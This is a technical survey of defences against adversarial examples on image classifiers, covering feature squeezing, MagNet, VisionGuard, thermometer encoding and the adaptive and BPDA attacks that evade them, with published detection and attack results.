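Rounding to 5 bits puts the possible pixel values about 0.032 apart. A pixel changed by 0.006 usually still rounds to the same value, which removes the change. A change of 0.9 moves the pixel by about 28 values, so the copy keeps nearly all of that difference.

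Median smoothing instead removes a large change, as long as it is isolated. In a 2 × 2 window, Xu and colleagues use the higher of the two middle values as the median. If the attacker sets two of the four pixels to 1.00, the new value is also 1.00, so the change remains.

The MNIST results fit this explanation well. With 1-bit copies, the detector caught every successful Carlini-Wagner L-infinity and L2 attack but only about 56% of the L0 attacks. With 3 × 3 median smoothing, it caught 89% to 100% of the L0 attacks but fewer of the L-infinity and L2 attacks than it did with 1-bit copies.

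On CIFAR-10, the squeezers differ much less in which attacks they detect best. The table gives detection rates for each squeezer with its own threshold and for the combined detector. Targeted attacks are designed to make the model predict the next label on the list.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 2 × 2 median | Non-local means | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (FGSM) | 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
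| Iterative | 5.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 37.7% | 98.1% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 80.9% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 9.6% | 98.1% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| JSMA | 4.1% | 83.7% | 28.6% | 83.7% |
| All eleven attacks | 30.9% | 83.6% | 49.0% | 84.5% |

Median smoothing matches or beats rounding on every attack, including those that spread small changes over many pixels. Adding the other two squeezers raises the overall detection rate by less than one percentage point.

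The shared threshold is probably one reason. Reducing ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to 5 bits changes the model's predictions so little that this squeezer can use a threshold of 0.33 on its own, which catches 80.9% of the L2 attacks in the table. In the combined detector, the threshold rises to 1.14 because of median smoothing. Xu and colleagues suggest giving each squeezer its own threshold but left this for later work.

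Combining squeezers helped more on the other two collections. On ImageNet, the combined detector caught 85.9% of the attacks, while the best single squeezer caught 81.6%. On MNIST, the combined detector caught 98.2% and the best single squeezer 90.3%.

### The simplest attacks are the hardest to catch

The combined detector caught only about 21% of the successful one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. For the iterative attack, the figures were 55% and 64%. Xu and colleagues were surprised, because these are two of the oldest methods. They are also quick to run. A one-step attack on a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.02 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack took six to seven minutes, and the detector caught nearly all of its results.

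Xu and colleagues suspect that the two older attacks escape detection because they make larger changes, while their squeezers suit small ones. That fits the one-step attack, whose changes to CIFAR-10 pictures were about three times as large by L2 distance as those of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. But it doesn't explain the results for the iterative attack on CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 55% of that attack's pictures, compared with at least 98% of those from the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, even though the iterative attack made smaller changes by both L2 and L-infinity distance.

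The goal of the attack probably matters too. A Carlini-Wagner attack changes the picture only just enough to fool the classifier, so removing a little of the change can undo it. The iterative attack keeps increasing the classifier's error until its budget runs out. If a squeezer removes part of that attack's change, the rest may still fool the classifier, and then both predictions agree on a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for such agreement.

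### MagNet: a learned filter

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017, also compares predictions on a picture and a filtered copy. Its filter is an autoencoder trained only on unaltered pictures, so it should rebuild those well and remove much of an attacker's change. MagNet can flag a picture if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly or if the classifier's predictions on the two versions differ.

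Xu and colleagues ran MagNet on their own adversarial examples. For a fair comparison, they raised the thresholds of feature squeezing until both methods had the same false positive rate:

| Collection | False positive rate, both | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet was clearly better than feature squeezing on digits and worse on small colour pictures. Feature squeezing's detection rate also depends heavily on the false positive rate allowed. Lowering that rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced detection by about 23 percentage points.

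The learned filter takes more work to set up because each new image dataset needs its own autoencoder, while a squeezer needs no training, only a threshold.

### Adaptive noise reduction

Liang and colleagues, who adjust the amount of rounding to each picture, measure how varied its pixel values are by their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A picture that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 values equally often has an entropy of 8. Below 4, the method rounds the pixels to two values, and between 4 and 5 it rounds them to four. Above 5, it rounds them to six and also smooths the picture by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a cross-shaped area. Smoothing can blur a picture too much, so for each pixel the method keeps either the rounded value or the smoothed one, whichever is closer to the original.

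Liang and colleagues tuned these settings only on one-step attacks, then also tested them on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The method caught 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial examples from static attackers, and 97.81% of the pictures it flagged were adversarial. At least three-quarters of those examples were handwritten digits, for which detection is easier.

On photographs, Liang and colleagues' method did well where feature squeezing did badly. It caught 78.90% of one-step attacks of size 2/255, with 89 false alarms from a test set of 1,489 photographs. Feature squeezing caught 43% at about the same attack size. The two tests used different classifiers, and Liang and colleagues used photographs of only zebras, pandas and cabs, so the set-up may explain part of the gap. The detection rules probably also contributed, because their method flags any change of label, while feature squeezing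 with its ImageNet threshold flags one only if about 61 percentage points of probability move.

### VisionGuard: JPEG copies

Xu and colleagues suggest JPEG compression as a squeezer worth trying but did not test it. In *VisionGuard*, Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) built a detector that compresses the image once, usually at quality 92, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the resulting probabilities. They also tried 3 × 3 median smoothing, which did less well than JPEG at quality 92 on most of their ImageNet attacks, and bit-depth reduction, which detected attacks so poorly that they left out the results.

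In place of the L1 distance, VisionGuard uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q, this is

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result depends on which list comes first, so the detector calculates it both ways and keeps the smaller value. In the worked example above, the tampered picture scores 1.84 and the ordinary one 0.009, a ratio of about 200, compared with 20 for the L1 distance. The larger ratio doesn't by itself make the detector better, because the threshold changes too.

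Kantaros and colleagues report results as AUROC scores, where random guessing scores 0.5. With quality-92 copies, VisionGuard scored between 0.86 and 0.998 on ImageNet, depending on the attack. On MNIST, it scored as low as 0.57 against one-step attacks. MagNet scored higher than VisionGuard in 10 of 13 tests on CIFAR-10, but VisionGuard scored higher in 11 of 13 on MNIST. The researchers did not compare the two on ImageNet because MagNet's autoencoder had not finished training after two weeks. VisionGuard took 0.08 seconds per ImageNet picture and needed no training.

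These scores aren't directly comparable with those for feature squeezing, which Kantaros and colleagues did not test. They counted both failed attacks and unaltered pictures that the classifier got wrong as adversarial. Their scores therefore partly measure how well the detector finds ordinary mistakes. They also used adversarial examples to choose the threshold, so in practice it would depend on which attacks the defender expected.

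Their test with random noise helps in judging false alarms. They added noise to ordinary pictures and checked whether VisionGuard's score could separate these from the clean ones. The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, so it could not. A little dust on a camera lens should therefore not set off the detector, though a deliberate change of similar size might.

### An outside test in 2021

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* is the most useful independent check because it tested eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks. It used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 labels). The table gives average detection rates against static attackers with full access to the classifier, with false positive rates in brackets. NIC, the strongest of the eight in these tests, looks for unusual activity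 in the network's inner layers.

| Collection | Feature squeezing | MagNet | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.61% (5.27%) | 78.69% (0.20%) | 99.84% (10.12%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.90% (5.07%) | 10.11% (0.77%) | 78.65% (10.08%) |
| SVHN | 35.07% (5.10%) | 40.40% (0.49%) | 85.67% (9.99%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.55% (5.33%) | 1.19% (0.90%) | 100% (10.09%) |

The false positive rates differ, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The version of MagNet in this test also used only the rebuilding error and left out the comparison of predictions.

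The review describes its results for feature squeezing as consistent with the original ones, which is fair for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where the average detection rate fell from about 85% to 44% with the same three squeezers. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks, because an average detection rate depends on the attacks tested as well as on the detector. Only two of the eleven attacks in the original CIFAR-10 test were one-step or iterative. In the review, 13 of the 18 were one-step, iterative or projected gradient descent (PGD), a form of the iterative attack that starts from a random point within the budget.

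Larger attacks were also harder to detect. Against PGD with an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 73.59% at a budget of 0.25 to 45.36% at 0.5. With an L-infinity limit, it fell from 8.20% at 8/255 to 0.20% at 16/255. At 16/255, the attack had made the wrong answers more stable under squeezing than most right ones. The detector's false positive rate was 5.07%, so it was about 25 times as likely to flag an ordinary picture as it was to flag a successful attack.

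Feature squeezing did better against some attackers who can see only the classifier's outputs. It caught 84.16% of the CIFAR-10 examples from HopSkipJump, which uses repeated queries to find a wrongly labelled picture close to the original. It caught only 22.46% when the attacker simply rotated and shifted the picture. The squeezers can't rotate a picture back, so they could undo little of this change.

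The review rates feature squeezing well on training and storage requirements because the method adds no model to train or store. However, it makes predictions slower.

### Toolkits and official guidance

The name "feature squeezing" is also used for a software defence that doesn't compare predictions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models, includes a class called FeatureSqueezing that only reduces bit depth. As documented in *art.defences.preprocessor*, the class passes the rounded copy to the model in place of the original, without flagging suspicious inputs. Its default of 8 bits leaves an ordinary 8-bit picture unchanged, so the user has to choose a lower setting for it to have any effect.

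Xu and colleagues advised against something close to this. They did not propose a single squeezer as a defence, and they warned that relying on the squeezed copy alone could create new opportunities for attackers. The library's documentation also includes a reminder to keep the defence's limitations in mind.

Another Python library, scio, keeps the original design in its *FeatureSqueezing* detector. Its built-in squeezers are bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, but it leaves out non-local means. It measures the L1 distance between the probabilities and, by default, takes the maximum across squeezers. Users can add their own squeezers as long as the copy has the same shape as the input.

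Official guidance covers broader categories of defence. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them, has two entries that match the uses of a reduced-fidelity copy, both reproduced in the database PromptRiskDB. "Adversarial Input Detection" means blocking malicious inputs when they reach the model, and a feature-squeezing detector would be one way to do it. "Input Restoration" means processing every input to remove or reverse a possible attack, as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does with its rounded copies.

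The current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), calls for tests against adaptive attackers. The detection rates above don't meet this call, because they all come from tests against static attackers. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Evasion Attack*, doesn't include comparing predictions on squeezed copies among the three classes of defence that it says have proved resilient. Those three are adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples; randomized smoothing, which bases the answer on many noisy copies of the input; and formal verification, which proves that no change to the input within a given limit can alter the answer.

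## Attacks that keep the squeezed and original predictions in agreement

To evade a feature-squeezing detector, an attacker must alter a picture so that the classifier mislabels it and gives every squeezed copy nearly the same probabilities as the altered picture. In practice, the copies usually have to get the same wrong label. The disagreement score must not exceed the detector's threshold, which allows far more disagreement on CIFAR-10 than on handwritten digits.

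### Searching past the rounding step

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, and feature squeezing was their first case. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack, in which an optimiser minimises

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the altered picture x′ and the original x. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two. At each step, the optimiser uses the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the loss.

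Median smoothing was easy to attack. Warren He and colleagues wrote a median filter that lets gradients through, and attacked the filter and the classifier as if they were one model. Rounding is harder to attack because it gives no useful gradient. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.201 both round to 0 in a 1-bit copy, so a tiny change to the pixel leaves the copy the same and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

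They got round this by trial and error. They ran the optimiser on the classifier without the rounding step, and after each step they rounded the current picture and checked whether the copy also had a wrong label. They repeated the search from several randomly disturbed versions of the original and kept the closest picture that worked. Nothing guarantees that such a search will succeed, as they acknowledge. (BPDA, a later technique, computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the rounding.)

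For the full detector, the optimiser gave equal weight to gradients from the altered picture and its smoothed copy. The rounded copy provided no gradient but still counted towards the disagreement score. He and colleagues kept a picture only if its score was below 0.3076, the threshold that worked best on MNIST for an early version of the detector. That version also compared the smoothed and rounded copies with each other.

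They sampled 100 test pictures from each collection and attacked the ones the classifier labelled correctly. The attack on the full detector succeeded on all of them. The table gives the mean L2 distance of the successful examples, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
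| Joint detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing hardly raised the distance, and on MNIST a larger 5 × 5 window lowered it to 0.612, less than half the undefended figure. Rounding helped on MNIST only at the most extreme setting. The distance was 1.69 with 2-bit copies and 1.43 with 3-bit copies.

The joint detector made the attacker change the picture about three times as much as an undefended classifier did, but on CIFAR-10 the changes were still tiny. A distance of 0.601, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, would change each value by just under 3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

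On CIFAR-10, the joint detector was easier to fool than rounding alone. This is surprising, because a picture that evades the joint detector will nearly always have a wrong label after rounding too, so it should also defeat rounding alone. The search against rounding alone therefore probably missed examples much closer to the original pictures. That search used no gradient from any squeezed copy, whereas the joint attack used one from the smoothed copy, which may have steered it towards changes that also survive rounding. Distances like these depend on the attack used, and a better attack might find smaller ones.

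On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the unaltered pictures. The attacker had made the predictions more stable under squeezing than they were on unaltered pictures, so a lower threshold would probably not have separated the two groups.

### A stricter threshold and random cut-offs

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code from He's group and ran it against their final MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. They also used a different classifier. The attack now succeeded on 68% of the digits when any wrong label counted, on 44% when the target was the next label on the list, and on 24% when the target was the least likely label. It took about 20 seconds per digit, around 60 times as long as the original Carlini-Wagner attack.

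They also objected that this attack could change any pixel by any amount. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the attack's success rate fell to 1% when it aimed for any wrong label and to 0% for both chosen labels.

The 1-bit squeezer explains most of this. Changes of up to 0.3 barely affect the 1-bit copy of a digit, so the model normally still labels the copy correctly. If it mislabels the altered picture, the two predictions differ. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit might do somewhat better than one clipped to it afterward, but it would face the same obstacle.

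Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test on colour pictures because they had no suitable version of the non-local means squeezer. Their answer about the stricter threshold also doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because their final threshold for that dataset was 1.1402, much looser than the 0.3076 that the earlier CIFAR-10 attack had already met.

They proposed making the squeezer unpredictable as a countermeasure. They drew the rounding cut-off for pixels from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. An attack tuned to a cut-off of exactly 0.5 can leave pixels only just past it, so a slightly different cut-off can round them the other way and produce a different copy.

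They also tested an attacker who prepares for random cut-offs by attacking cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) generalizes this idea by averaging gradients over many random draws. The table gives attack success rates with no limit on how much a pixel can change. The figures for random cut-offs are averages over ten runs.

| Attacker's goal | Fixed cut-off | Random cut-off | Random cut-off, attack on three cut-offs |
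|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next label | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely label | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Randomness helped a lot against the attacker who ignored it. The attacker who planned for three cut-offs removed more than half of that benefit, and all of it when aiming for the least likely label. But this attacker had to change the images more. When aiming for any wrong label, the mean L2 distance rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues describe many of the resulting digits as unrecognisable or suspicious.

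### Raising the attack's confidence

An attacker may not need to build the detector into the attack. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) took existing attacks on the bare classifier and made them stronger. A classifier gives each label a raw score before it gives probabilities. The Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, is how far the wrong label's raw score must exceed every other label's. The original feature-squeezing tests used a κ of 10.

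Suppose only two labels matter and squeezing reduces the wrong label's lead by 12. A lead of 10 becomes −2, so the model labels the squeezed copy correctly and the detector flags the picture. A lead of 30 becomes 18, so the wrong label's probability is almost exactly 1 both before and after squeezing. The disagreement score is then close to 0, well below even the strict MNIST threshold.

Sharma and Chen used the same classifiers and thresholds as the final feature-squeezing detector and took 100 random pictures from each collection. They tested the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and EAD, a variant that also keeps the L1 distance small and so tends to make larger changes to fewer pixels. The distances below are means for successful attacks aimed at producing any wrong label.

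| Attack and κ | Any wrong label | Next label | Least likely label | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner, 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST, EAD, 10 | 24% | 7% | 7% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, EAD, 30 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
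| CIFAR-10, EAD, 10 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD, 50 | 94% | 96% | 90% | 1.55 | 0.21 |

At a κ of 70, both attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture for all three goals. The older iterative attack also reached 100% on CIFAR-10. When any wrong label counted as success, it required changes of up to 0.07 per pixel value, compared with a limit of 0.008 in the original tests.

These results also cast doubt on the success rates in the reply. Against the MNIST detector with the strict threshold, the attack that took the detector into account succeeded 68% of the time at a mean L2 distance of 2.80, while EAD with a κ of 20 succeeded 80% of the time at 2.77. The gap was wider for the least likely label, where the first attack succeeded 24% of the time at 4.67 and EAD 78% at 4.12. An attack that ignores the detector should not beat one designed around it. Xu and colleagues had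 kept the old attack settings and changed only the target threshold, so a lack of tuning for the new detector probably explains much of their attack's lower success rates.

### A few large changes or many small ones

The two sides' claims about MNIST can both be true because they concern different attackers. He and colleagues looked for a small L2 distance and set no limit on the change to any single pixel. Xu and colleagues found that the detector holds when no pixel may change by more than 0.3. When they ran the adaptive attack themselves, the largest change to a pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, depending on the attack's goal. In Sharma and Chen's successful MNIST attacks at the highest confidence setting, it averaged between 0.83 and 1.0. Many of these digits therefore have some pixels that changed almost completely from black to white or from white to black.

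Neither measure is always stricter than the other. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If an attacker flips 23 of them completely, the L2 distance is about 4.8, roughly the mean for the joint detector in the first table. If the attacker changes all 784 by 0.3, the L2 distance is 8.4. The limit of 0.3 per pixel rules out the first image and allows the second, even though the second is much further from the original by L2.

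Two altered images can have the same largest pixel change but differ in how visible the changes are. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) compared EAD with the iterative attack PGD, with both set up so that the largest pixel change (the L-infinity distance) was about 0.8. EAD's digits looked much closer to the originals, with a mean L2 distance of 2.64 compared with 13.27 for PGD's. PGD left visible noise even when the largest pixel change was 0.3. Sharma and Chen concluded that L-infinity distance shouldn't be the only measure of how visible a change is.

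Other work on MNIST suggests that the 0.3 limit is unusually favorable to a 1-bit squeezer. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) examined a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which kept 88.79% accuracy at that limit. Simply rounding the input did about as well. But attacks limited by L2 or L0 could fool the trained classifier with changes as small as those needed to fool an undefended one.

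A picture's meaning can also change without any pixel crossing the cut-off. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples in which people read the altered picture as a different digit, though its 1-bit copy is identical to the original's. The paper's toy classifier uses only the 1-bit copy, so it still predicts the original digit with high confidence.

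On CIFAR-10, the objection about large pixel changes is much weaker. With a κ of 50, the largest pixel change in the Carlini-Wagner examples averaged between 0.13 and 0.18, depending on the goal, which is well below the limit of 0.3. But 0.3 is a very generous limit for colour pictures, where attacks often have to stay within 8/255, or about 0.031.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) tested squeezers on ImageNet photographs at about that tighter limit. Its attack must fool both a classifier and a tool that highlights the parts of a picture behind the classifier's answer. To evade smoothing, the attack adds the difference between the original and squeezed predictions to the loss. To evade rounding, it first finds a rounded picture that the classifier mislabels, then looks within the limit for an unrounded picture that gets nearly the same probabilities.

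The table shows detection rates before and after the attack took the squeezer into account, for two highlighting tools, MASK and RTS.

| Squeezer | MASK, before | MASK, after | RTS, before | RTS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 84.1% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 29.4% |
| 3-bit | 89.2% | 35.9% | 88.3% | 13.9% |
| 3 × 3 smoothing | 98.6% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Non-local means | 74.7% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 29.4% |

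So attackers can evade these squeezers on photographs without changing any pixel by much. But the test covered only one squeezer at a time, and evading several at once within the same limit would be harder.

### Why several weak checks stay weak

If three detectors each missed 10% of attacks, and their misses were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. This makes combining detectors attractive, but the calculation fails if the examples that fool one detector also tend to fool the others.

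He and colleagues measured this overlap on CIFAR-10 with three detectors that other groups had designed separately. Gong's group trained a classifier to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Metzen's group trained one to do the same from the activity in the network's inner layers. Feinman's group built a detector that checks whether the activity in the last hidden layer is typical of ordinary pictures. The rows show which detector an example was built to fool, and the columns show how often it fooled each detector.

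| Built to fool | Gong | Metzen | Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Examples that fooled either of the first two detectors nearly always fooled Feinman's too, so adding Feinman's to one of them would catch few extra attacks. Examples built for Feinman's detector usually failed against the other two. When He and colleagues attacked all three together, the L2 distance rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18, barely more than it took to fool the strongest detector alone.

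They did not measure transfer between squeezers, so applying this explanation to feature squeezing is an inference. The distances fit the explanation, though, because fooling the joint detector on MNIST required only 23% more change than fooling 1-bit rounding alone.

They found a similar weakness in a defence that combines one general classifier with a set of specialists, each trained on some of the labels. On MNIST, their attack made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a randomly chosen wrong label, although the defence's designers had assumed that an attacker could not fool them all at once. The mean distance between the original and altered images was 2.50, compared with 1.38 for an attack on a single classifier.

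*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found even stronger transfer between detectors of the same type. It studies pictures that are heavily altered without changing the classifier's answer. A detector based on the network's inner features caught all of these pictures when the attack didn't take the detector into account, and none when it did. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also caught none. The attacker needed to know what kind of detector was in use, but not its exact settings.

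Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims for detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector reliable against changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier reliable up to ε/2. The classifier takes a picture that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, searches everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The unaltered original is within range, so the search will find something. Whatever it finds is within ε of the original, so a reliable detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

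The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof can be used to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The same test doesn't count against feature squeezing on MNIST, because reliable detection at 0.3 would imply reliable classification at 0.15, and the trained MNIST classifier already kept most of its accuracy at 0.3.

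### Later tests of the detector

Researchers still use feature squeezing as a standard comparison. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls it one of the best-established methods of its kind and says that attackers can design examples to avoid it. But some new comparisons use only static attacks, which do not adapt to the defense.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 against 13 static attacks in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. The detector sorted ordinary and adversarial pictures correctly 86.0% of the time for the Carlini-Wagner attack, 60.9% for the one-step attack and 50.0% for an attack on a picture's frequencies. The last figure is about what guessing would score on an even mix. The detector was also weak against the one-step attack in the original 2017 results. Kaul and colleagues did not test an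 attack designed to evade feature squeezing, so their figures probably overstate how well it works.

Static tests can be too easy for a detector to pass, even when the attackers know nothing about it. *MEAD* (2022) evaluates detectors against several attack strategies at once, and most of the leading detectors it tested did far worse than against one attack at a time. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the attack stays within its limit, and reporting how often it succeeds.

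Kaul and colleagues attacked their own detector, which uses a secret form of rounding. The detector multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. With a multiplier of 100, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, and a secret bit decides whether it moves down to 37 or up to 41. The detector then compares how the original and the rounded picture relate to other pictures in the collection. It scored above 95% on 12 of the 13 static attacks, and between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew everything except the secret bits. It did much better than the random cut-offs of 2017, but so far only its designers have made adaptive attacks on it.

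## Bit-depth reduction and JPEG as defences, and the gradient attack that defeated them

When a defence replaces the input with a reduced-fidelity copy, the attacker only has to make the model mislabel the copy. In 2017 this still looked hard for some kinds of copy, such as those made by rounding, because most strong attacks follow gradients and rounding removes them.

### Five transformations and what the attacker knew

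*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, tested five ways of changing a picture before it reaches the classifier:

- rounding to 3 bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75
- cropping and rescaling, which enlarges 30 random pieces of the picture and averages the predictions for them
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the simplest picture that fits them
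- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from similar 5 × 5 patches in a library of a million patches, all cut from unaltered photographs.

The classifier was ResNet-50, which labels about 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues attacked it with the one-step method, the iterative method, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They measured an attack's strength as the L2 size of the change divided by that of the picture, so a strength of 0.06 means the change is 6% as large as the picture.

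They ran the defences in three main settings:

| Attacker's target | Defender's model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | The same model | Cropping 40–60% correct, variance minimisation and quilting 30–40% |
| Ordinary model | Model retrained on transformed pictures | Quilting withstood 80–90% of attacks |
| Retrained model | The same retrained model | Cropping, variance minimisation and quilting up to 50% correct; rounding and JPEG weak |

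Retraining helped a lot in the second setting, partly because an ordinary network makes more mistakes on transformed pictures even without an attack. The best combination there used cropping, variance minimisation, quilting and a different network. It scored between 70.37% and 71.52% against the four attacks, compared with 75.10% on unaltered pictures.

In the third setting, the attacker had the retrained network, and rounding and JPEG gave little protection. At a strength of 0.06, the other three transformations scored between 30.51% and 49.52%. A model trained with a form of adversarial training scored 69.15% against the one-step attack but only 1.84% against DeepFool. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their defences in one respect, because the attacker didn't know about the transformation.

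That was true in all three settings. Guo and colleagues nevertheless criticise other defences for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They argued that theirs would hold up because a strong transformation should both block gradients and involve chance, as variance minimisation and quilting do. They thought median smoothing was probably weak because gradients pass through it. They also expected rounding and JPEG to be weaker than variance minimisation and quilting because they block gradients but give the same result every time.

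### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) built the rounding into the network's input. The encoding replaces each pixel value x with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, the entry in position k is 1 if x is greater than k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, pixels of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, much like the column in a thermometer.

A popular explanation of adversarial examples is that networks behave largely linearly, so thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. The encoding was meant to break this linearity by introducing jumps in the input.

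Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on a row of ones and zeros, so the defence's designers wrote an attack for such codes and trained the network on the adversarial examples it produced. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the best accuracy against the strongest attack then known from 50.00% to 79.16%. On MNIST, the gain was smaller, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

### Why rounding blocks a gradient attack

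Write g for the rounding step and f for the attacker's objective, such as the network's error, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient for a single pixel is

f′(g(x)) · g′(x)

The first factor is the slope of the objective at the rounded value. The second is the slope of the rounding function, whose graph is a staircase. That slope is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps, so the product is zero almost everywhere, however sensitive the network is. With a zero gradient, the one-step attack leaves the picture unchanged.

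But a zero gradient doesn't mean that there are no adversarial examples nearby. It only means that this kind of search can't find them.

### BPDA step by step

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round the problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Round or compress the current picture exactly as the defence does, and run the classifier on the copy.
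2. Calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to the copy. This works normally, because the network after the rounding step is smooth enough.
3. Pass that gradient back through a smooth substitute for the rounding step. For rounding and JPEG, the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.
4. Move the unrounded picture a little in the resulting direction and keep it within the perturbation budget.

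The identity function is a reasonable substitute for the reduction g because a useful copy has to look much like the original. If g(x) ≈ x, then the slope of g is roughly 1 over any distance larger than one quantisation step. The attacker therefore uses the network's gradient at the copy as if it were the gradient at the original.

For example, a defence might round a pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 while an attacker tries to raise the rounded value. The pixel starts at 0.30, which rounds to 0.25. The true gradient is zero, because 0.31 also rounds to 0.25. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity function in the backward pass, the gradient is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by 0.10 to 0.40. That rounds to 0.50, which raises the model's input by 0.25.

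Two steps of 0.05 would also work. The first raises the pixel to 0.35, which doesn't change the copy, but the attack keeps the unrounded value, so the second takes the pixel past the boundary at 0.375.

With a budget of only 0.05, the attacker can't push this pixel across the boundary, so rounding protects it completely. But a photograph has many other pixels, some of them closer to a boundary. Suppose pixel values are evenly spread, the defence rounds to 3 bits and the budget is 8/255. Then the attacker can push about 22 pixels in 100 across a boundary in the direction that helps the attack, and each of those changes by about 0.143 in the copy.

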